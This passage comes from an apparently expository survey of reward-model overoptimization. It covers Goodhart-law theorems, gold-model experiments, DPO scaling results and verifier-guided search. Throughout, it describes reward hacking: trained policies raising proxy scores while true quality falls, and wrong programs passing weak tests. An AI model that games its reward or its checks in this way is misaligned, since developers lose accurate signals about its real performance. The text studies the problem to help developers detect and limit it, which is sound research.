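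The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy score and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve performance on the goal. They worry more about teams that hold KL divergence at a fixed target, because once the proxy score is large, a policy may gain more from making its rare hacks more extreme than from keeping its ordinary answers good.

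The difference between the tails also appears under a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only the outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, the average goal score returns to the base policy's level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. If the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, the average goal score rises without limit. The table gives results for a standard normal goal and two independent errors, each with variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

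| Proxy threshold | KL in nats, heavy-tailed error | Goal score, heavy-tailed error | KL in nats, normal error | Goal score, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.30 | 15.1 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 0.15 | 53.2 | 5.05 |

The turn is gradual and comes early, although at the two lowest thresholds the proxy with heavy-tailed error looks like the better one. The turn occurs because when a sum of two light-tailed quantities is very large, both are usually fairly large, whereas with a heavy tail, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of the sum. An extreme proxy score then mostly reflects a huge error and gives almost no information about the goal.

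The heavy-tailed column approaches zero but never goes below it because the error is independent of the goal, so a better outcome is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. In their analysis, the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that dependence matters too, with an example in which the goal is exponentially distributed and the heavy-tailed error depends on it. As selection gets stronger, the average goal score falls to zero, the lowest value the goal can take, which is worse than not optimizing.

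To check whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the models' scores, since the errors can't be observed directly. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, Starling's scores were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, while the scores from a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked normal.

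Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The theorem requires extreme scores that raise the average far more with far less divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a different reward, such as trading profit, could well have a heavy tail. Capping the reward would prevent the problem, but it would also remove a trading agent's incentive to avoid very large losses.

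The evidence for light tails is fairly good, at least for these two models. There is much less support for the assumption that error and goal are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. In their example, the goal is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal and more accurate than the independent version, yet it does worse under selection. An excellent outcome has no error, so it scores above 6 only if its true value is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws, while a mediocre outcome needs only an error of about three standard deviations.

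The goal score in this example peaks at about 0.74, with the threshold near 1, and drops to 0.32 at a threshold of 4. Its limit as the threshold rises is 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre outcomes with goal scores near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than other mediocre outcomes do, and this advantage eventually dominates. The example still supports their argument, since the goal score would have grown without bound if the errors had been independent and of the same size.

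If Gao and colleagues' reward models had light-tailed errors, independent noise can't explain the lasting decline they saw in goal scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and goal were dependent, so that whatever earned an undeserved score also made the answers worse. They can't rule out that these OpenAI models had heavier tails than the open models they measured.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

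Such dependence can arise from competition for resources. If time, money or screen space used for one good thing is unavailable for another, a proxy that counts only some good things will reward taking resources from the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value. Raising any attribute increases the goal but also uses limited resources. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

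Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, then shifts resources evenly along the limit of the budget:

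| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade improves the goal, because raising a neglected attribute has a low cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the goal gained per unit of cost an attribute's sensitivity. Here it is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s, so revenue starts with seven times the sensitivity of diversity. The goal peaks when the sensitivities are equal, with every attribute at 5. It then falls at an increasing rate, dropping 1.9 points while the proxy score gains its last 0.14 points.

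A developer who could measure the goal would have plenty of warning of this turn, because the goal gained per point of proxy score falls from 0.7 in the first step of the table to 0.3 in the second. But the example, unlike the theorems, assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing. A wasteful optimizer could destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only safe choice against such an optimizer is to switch it off immediately.

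Their main theorem gives a condition under which full optimization of any incomplete proxy pushes the goal score down to any chosen level, provided some ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that meet the cost constraint and have a goal score of at least u is closed and bounded. The converse also holds. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition when the goal and the cost are sums over attributes, the sensitivity of each attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and the marginal cost stays above some positive minimum.

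Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attributes the proxy ignores may have minimum values that limit the damage. In Neth's example, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero. Fully optimizing the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the goal's value is 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) but a gain of 0.25 from a start at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it rules out any goal with a worst possible value, and proxies surely fail for some of those goals too.

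Neth's replacement compares the end state with the present. If some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, then optimization that settles on a best state for the proxy will leave people worse off than they started. These conditions are easier to check against a real case. A university department that maximizes its publication count may well accept slightly less significant papers, but would prefer its present output to any number of worthless ones. Like the original theorem, Neth's result concerns only the end of the process, so the goal score could start falling immediately or after a very long time.

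Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a way to avoid this failure. If the optimizer is efficient and the proxy counts the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, optimization improves the goal for at least a small distance. People can then choose a new proxy and continue, as long as they react faster than the optimizer moves. Neth objects that people would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, and they usually use a proxy because they can't.

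### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why a proxy starts to fail under stronger optimization. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, with a reward for each action in each state. Each policy corresponds to a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Any reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it collects.

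If the policy always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it moves straight along the proxy's direction while inside the polytope. The goal rises too if the angle between the proxy's and the goal's directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face, which means it has stopped taking some action in some state and can't reduce it further. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the goal.

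A two-dimensional example shows the corner. Let a policy be a point (x, y) that starts at (0, 0), with x and y at most 1. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is 2x − y, so the angle between them is 53 degrees. The policy first moves to (1, 0.5), where the proxy score is 2.5 and the goal score is 1.5. Since x can't rise further, the policy then moves to (1, 1), where the proxy score is 3 and the goal score is 1. Each added point of proxy score raises the goal score by 0.6 points on the first stretch and lowers it by 1 point on the second. The goal score changes continuously, but its slope changes abruptly at (1, 0.5), and measurements of the goal on the first stretch would not have revealed this change in advance.

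The goal can fall at a face only if the angle between proxy and goal exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. Accurate proxies therefore fail less often. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so each new face tends to be riskier. The directions of the goal and proxy are the same everywhere, so the proxy's error does not change along the path, and the failure comes entirely from the limits on what the policy can do.

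To see how common this is, they generated small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, random networks of states, and trees. In each, they drew a random goal and another random reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The goal score rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, and it is weak evidence about proxies that people design or train with care. But the runs show that the effect doesn't require a clever agent or an unusual environment.

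Their stopping rule uses the proxy alone. Assume the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, and measure how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of distance moved through the polytope. Stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction.

The policy's next step would make at least one goal within the angle θ worse below this limit, but none above it. If the gain per distance keeps shrinking along the path, the rule therefore gives the best worst-case result over all the goals that the designer hasn't ruled out.

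In the example, the proxy's direction has length 2.24, and θ = 53 degrees gives a limit of 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance. The second gains only 1, which is below the limit, so the rule stops the policy at the corner. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 25 degrees, the limit would have been 0.95 and the policy would have continued to the end. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is set too small, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

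In their experiments, where they knew the correct angle, the rule prevented every decline. It also gave up achievable goal reward, on average about 10% in the random networks and 44% in the grids with a cliff, because it stops as soon as any permitted goal would suffer, even if the actual one would have kept improving. The rule also requires estimates of how often a policy takes every action in every state. For a large system, these estimates would be noisy and take a lot of computation. This is a severe obstacle for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far.

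### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates what it would take to avoid these failures by making the proxy more accurate when the agent is extremely capable. In its model, the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer finalizes it before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

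The paper compares an agent that follows a random policy with an extremely capable agent that maximizes a random reward function. The first mostly does no harm. For instance, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there. The second is much worse because it rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary criterion. The paper counts performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the performance of these two agents.

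The other ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, given how the world actually works. Let p be the expected attainability of the most attainable outcome. For goal scores between −1 and 1 that are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, they prove that a proxy whose optimization performs at least as well as V† must contain at least

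(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the goal. Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the goal score when the agent maximizes the best reward function that contains no information. The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with the stated probabilities.

Their proof for a simplified case explains where 1/p comes from. In it, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups. Only one group is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent learns which group it is and picks the outcome there that the proxy scores highest. So the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Doing this more reliably than chance takes some information for each group, and since the groups are independent, the amounts add up.

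Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a 90% probability of safety. Each group then needs 8.5 bits. If p is one in a million, the total is 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. If p is one in a trillion, the total is about a terabyte. A human comparison of two answers provides at most one bit, so even the megabyte would require at least 8.5 million comparisons, unless the designer has other sources of information, such as the human writing that language models learn from.

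Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on such numbers. In their example of a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, finding one takes about 10 bits, and it would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare.

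The assumption that goal scores are independent across outcomes matters even more. Under this assumption, a designer who learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, so the basic theorem rules out a property that might keep the proxy from failing.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption. They divide the outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same goal score and scores are independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If every outcome in a cell is attainable exactly when the others are, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and generalization doesn't reduce the bound.

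At the opposite extreme, suppose a cell contains 10 million outcomes, each attainable independently with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then almost certainly reach some outcome in the cell, so p is close to 1 and 8.5 bits are enough. Broad descriptions such as "the power grid keeps working and nobody gets hurt" cover a huge number of detailed outcomes, and a capable agent could presumably achieve at least one of them in most circumstances. Learned proxies also generalize across cells, which the relaxed theorem doesn't allow, but they can generalize wrongly in unfamiliar regions. The theorem is best read as describing what happens where generalization fails, and it doesn't determine how large that region is.

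Marklund and colleagues pair this pessimistic result with what they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximizes λ times the expected proxy score minus its KL divergence from a harmless base policy, so λ corresponds to the strength b. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero make the agent do better than the base policy. This requires only that policies in the base mixture that look equally good sometimes differ in true value. The covariance rule makes this plausible, since even a crude proxy can have a positive covariance with the goal at λ = 0.

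If that budget is below the bound, the same proxy leads to catastrophe under unlimited optimization. So there must be a turning point in between, but the theorems don't show where it is or how steep the decline is. The law also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every proxy with a little information about the goal will help.

### Which assumptions produce which curve

| Assumptions | Goal score as optimization gets stronger | Warning under weaker optimization |
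|---|---|---|
| Independent light-tailed noise, KL penalty | Never falls | None needed |
| Jointly normal goal and error | A straight line, up or down | The direction shows at once |
| Independent heavy-tailed error, selection above a threshold (Kwa and colleagues) | Rises, then gradually returns to the base level | Gains shrink, but only after the proxy has looked good |
| Omitted features, curved budget, efficient optimizer (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Turns gradually, then falls faster and faster | Gain per point of proxy score shrinks from the start |
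| Flat faces, steepest ascent (Karwowski and colleagues) | May turn at a sharp corner | None in the goal score before the corner |
| Independent goal scores, too little information (Marklund and colleagues) | Can improve at first, catastrophic in the limit | Not specified |

In both the model with omitted features and the model with flat faces, the optimizer reaches a limit and can then raise the proxy score further only by giving up something the goal needs. The models differ in the shape of the limit. A curved limit acts like many tiny faces, each of which changes the path's direction slightly, so the path bends smoothly. A real policy's path may also look smooth, because its polytope has a vast number of faces and penalties that keep the policy partly random stop it before it reaches them. But one face that cuts off an important action could still produce a corner in the path.

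None of these models makes the goal itself collapse at a boundary, as one of the two invented goals did in the argument from distribution shift. The mathematics therefore supports the expectation of a gradual divergence more than that argument alone suggests. But this expectation depends on the proxy's errors, or the limits on the policy, changing smoothly with optimization strength, and no theorem here establishes that for a trained reward model.

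## Experiments with reward models whose true score is known

Training runs could show which of these curves real reward models produce if researchers could measure the goal at each strength of optimization. Measuring it with human judges is very expensive, because the differences are small and every point on the curve takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true score and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels to serve as proxies.

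### The gold-model experiment

The large model, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training language models to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. In each of 100,000 pairs, the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores. As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

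This is an average over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The highest out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the correct answer, so its scores are "gold" only in the sense that the experiment treats them as true.

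### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, with the base policy's average score set to zero. The best-of-n results followed d(α − βd), and the reinforcement learning results followed d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends down.

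The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, and the slope of the second is α − β − β log d. Setting each to zero gives the turning point:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Turning point, as a value of d | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the turning point | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the turning point | 7.4 times that at the turning point |

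(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, but its turning point is more sensitive to the constants. Raising α/β by 10% moves the turning point, measured in nats, up by 21% for best-of-n and by 49% for reinforcement learning if α/β starts at 2. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very weak optimization. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra constant.

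The normal example from the argument about distribution shift produces the first formula exactly. For goal A (x − x²/8, with x as the proxy), the gain at strength b was b − b²/8 and the KL divergence was b²/2, so b = √2·d. Substituting gives

gain = d(√2 − d/4),

with α = 1.41 and β = 0.25. The formula puts the turning point at d = 2.83, or 8 nats, as before. A proxy that leaves out one small quadratic term is therefore enough to produce the best-of-n curve. This doesn't prove that reward models err in that way, but it shows that the curve needs no complicated explanation.

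The early rise in proportion to d has a more general explanation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds how much any policy can gain within K nats of the base policy when gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or 1.41σd. Even a perfect proxy can't exceed this limit, and goal A, whose proxy is almost perfect near the base policy, starts out at nearly the maximum rate.

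### The prediction beyond n = 1,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to data from weaker optimization and compared the extrapolated curve with data from stronger optimization. This is a less demanding test, because they already had the data from stronger optimization when they chose the formula.

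Using sixty times as many answers increased d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The prediction could still have failed over that distance. For goal B from the earlier example, which drops by 20 points when x exceeds 4, a parabola through the gains at b = 1 and b = 2 predicts a gain of about 1.7 at b = 2.6, which is 30% further out, but the true gain there is about 1.0. The successful prediction is therefore some evidence against a sudden change of regime just beyond 6 nats, at least in the average over questions, but it is little evidence about what happens at 20 or 50 nats.

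The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it satisfactorily, and their extrapolations underestimated it at high KL divergence.

### Proxy size, policy size and the KL penalty

β fell smoothly as the proxy's number of parameters grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of that number. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, so by the formula in the table, larger proxies had a later turning point and a higher peak. The amount of training data also mattered, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for its effect.

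Policy size hardly affected the turning point. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. One explanation they suggest is that training against a reward model works like updating a prior, and a larger policy only provides a better prior.

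The KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty didn't improve the gold score any more than stopping sooner would have. This result may be sensitive to the training settings. The training algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The paper has no explanation for this difference.

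### Whether the decline is extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart. Independent normal noise can't make the gold score fall, so β must have another cause, which they expect to be mainly extremal Goodhart.

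This conclusion rests on elimination, and the curves alone don't establish it, because other kinds of error also produce a hump. Independent heavy-tailed errors do, and so does the proxy that Kwa and colleagues constructed, which is unbiased at every level of the goal but noisier for mediocre outcomes. A more direct test, which the fitted curves don't provide, would measure how unusual each selected answer is compared with the proxy's training data and check whether the proxy overrates the unusual ones.

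*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably atypical, so the method lowers its score. With ordinary best-of-n, performance rose and then fell as n grew, as usual, but with the lowered scores it kept improving. If the reward model's errors were random noise, they would affect typical answers as often as atypical ones, and penalizing atypical answers shouldn't help much. The result therefore supports the extremal explanation, at least for the reward models in that experiment.

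It is less clear which form of extremal Goodhart is at work. A smooth average suggests model insufficiency, where a small error grows steadily. But the average would also be smooth if the proxy failed beyond a boundary that lay at a different distance for each question. The averaging hides a lot of variation, such as the gold score jumping up and down as n grew for the riddle about the sponge.

### Training without a separate reward model

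Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where β is again the weight on the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r = β·log(π/π_base) + a constant for each question.

Every policy therefore implies a reward function, and DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts people's choices. DPO doesn't query a separate proxy, and in basic DPO the policy doesn't generate answers during training. One might hope that this removes the problem.

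Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. They tested each method with seven values of β. The goal score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This share rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models trained with loose constraints did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

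Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence itself. A parabola in d, their formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Win rates under the new methods therefore also rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but the data don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and its performance began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This need not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because in DPO the policy and the implied reward model are the same network. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies also did better in the earlier experiments.

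Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implied reward a linear function of answer length could explain. Length explained a much larger share for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two, and a larger share at every size when the model stayed closer to its base policy. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from its base policy, extrapolates from the simplest features. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and it may have made overoptimization worse.

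DPO can go wrong outside its data because the loss compares only answers that appear there. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A policy that gives each of these two a probability of one half minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives practically all its probability to the third answer, which does not appear in the data. In a small simulation, networks trained with each of the three methods moved probability from sequences in the data to sequences missing from it. Here the policy itself extrapolates badly, whereas in ordinary training a separate reward model extrapolates and the policy follows it.

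### Replications with newer models

The original experiments used GPT-3 models, and researchers have since repeated parts of them with much better models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and a recent 4-billion-parameter chat model as the base policy. They collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions, enough for best-of-n to reach about 8 nats. They also estimated the behavior of the ideal KL-penalized policy by reweighting the same answers with exp(b × proxy score). They mainly studied the highest gold score a proxy could deliver and how that peak grows with the amount of data. The same formula fitted the peaks well under both kinds of optimization, and fairly well when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. The original experiment didn't test this kind of noise, which is present in people's choices.

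*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested proxies that were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each proxy read two stories and named the better one, some immediately and others after reasoning in writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. The researchers trained the policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new stories from the current policy and uses the proxy to choose between them. They then converted the gold judge's verdicts on the resulting stories into Elo ratings, as in chess.

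The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than the judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the last step. By the same step, a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size was at 542, although that judge was much less accurate on the fixed stories. The reasoning and direct judges were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning itself caused the worse results.

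These results cast doubt on using a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons to predict how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss were about equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of data. But in the DPO experiments, accuracy had no visible relation to summary quality among models of the same size. Raychev and colleagues compared judges from different stages of one training run and found that a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Held-out comparisons come from the familiar range of answers, so accuracy on them need not carry over to the answers an optimized policy writes.

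Policy size may matter, at least with some proxies. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. Gao and colleagues had expected this pattern but did not find it. However, the comparison is by training step, and the larger policy may have peaked earlier only because it moved further per step. With judges that answered without reasoning first, larger policies did better and did not peak early.

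The evidence so far is that overoptimization is common and that a good proxy can postpone it beyond the range that people test. The largest model trained with IPO hardly declined, and the six best runs in the story-writing experiments all peaked within about the last 40 steps. Loosening the constraint also helped in the story-writing experiments, where the smallest of the five values of β tested gave the highest gold rating. All these runs might have declined later, but they don't support the stronger claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) that eventual decline is "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives".

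### Searches guided by imperfect verifiers

In programming and mathematics, the proxy is often a verifier, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. These tasks are useful for research because the true score doesn't have to come from another reward model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then checked that program with much more thorough tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

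Whether more attempts can do harm here depends on how one counts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct answer when the system draws N answers and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts. If a is the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, the chance is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

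The chance of success never falls as the system draws more answers. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The chance of success is then 18% with one answer, 48% with four and 69% with sixteen, and it stays at 69% however many more the system draws.

When wrong answers are penalized, making more attempts eventually lowers the average value. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example with the same penalty, half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct program per attempt and no false passes. The other half are impossible, but 5% of attempts pass the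 tests. The average value is 0.15 with one attempt and 0.18 with two, and it is negative from six attempts on. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and further attempts mostly add false passes on the impossible ones.

In this example the tests are as reliable on the tenth attempt at a task as on the first. The average declines because the tasks still open are increasingly the hard ones. This resembles extremal Goodhart because selection changes the population, but none of the answers are of an unfamiliar kind. A rise and fall in an average is therefore even less conclusive than the reward-model experiments suggest. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish their setting from that of Gao and colleagues.

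Verifiers that give scores behave more like reward models. Iyengar shows that if the system submits the highest-scoring answer, its chance of success tends towards the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which can be lower than the share further down. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single accept-or-reject verdict from a language model. On mathematics problems, the combined score did much better than the single verdict.

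The same reasoning limits where Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula can apply. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the answers with the highest proxy scores, so the gold score must level off at the gold score of those answers. The fitted parabola can describe the range they tested and some way beyond, but it keeps falling without limit. They remark that the β term eventually leads to an unbounded loss, but this doesn't follow for best-of-n if gold scores have a lower limit.

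Accuracy can also decline when a search uses the verifier to guide unfinished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that such searches start well ahead of plain repeated sampling but lose much of their lead by about 16 samples. With more candidates, accuracy stalled and sometimes fell. The drop was larger on problems unlike those the verifier had trained on, as one would expect if poor extrapolation caused it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores.

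A stronger model can also make a fixed verifier less reliable. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program is more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weaker model. Both findings can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs, but the ones they do write are closer to being right. Similarly, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model cleared a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter model. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that each model's correct answers passed at the same rate. The larger model's answers all seem to score higher, right or wrong. A uniform shift like that does not affect best-of-n, which only ranks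 answers from the same model. This may partly explain why policy size mattered so little in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold score represents human judgement well only where the gold model is accurate. That model, the InstructGPT reward model, learned from people's comparisons of ordinary answers, so it has to extrapolate on heavily optimized ones, as the proxies do. The experiment measures how far a small model's scores depart from a large model's, but not how far the large model's scores depart from people's judgements. At high optimization strengths, where the curves are most interesting, the results are therefore least informative about human judgement.

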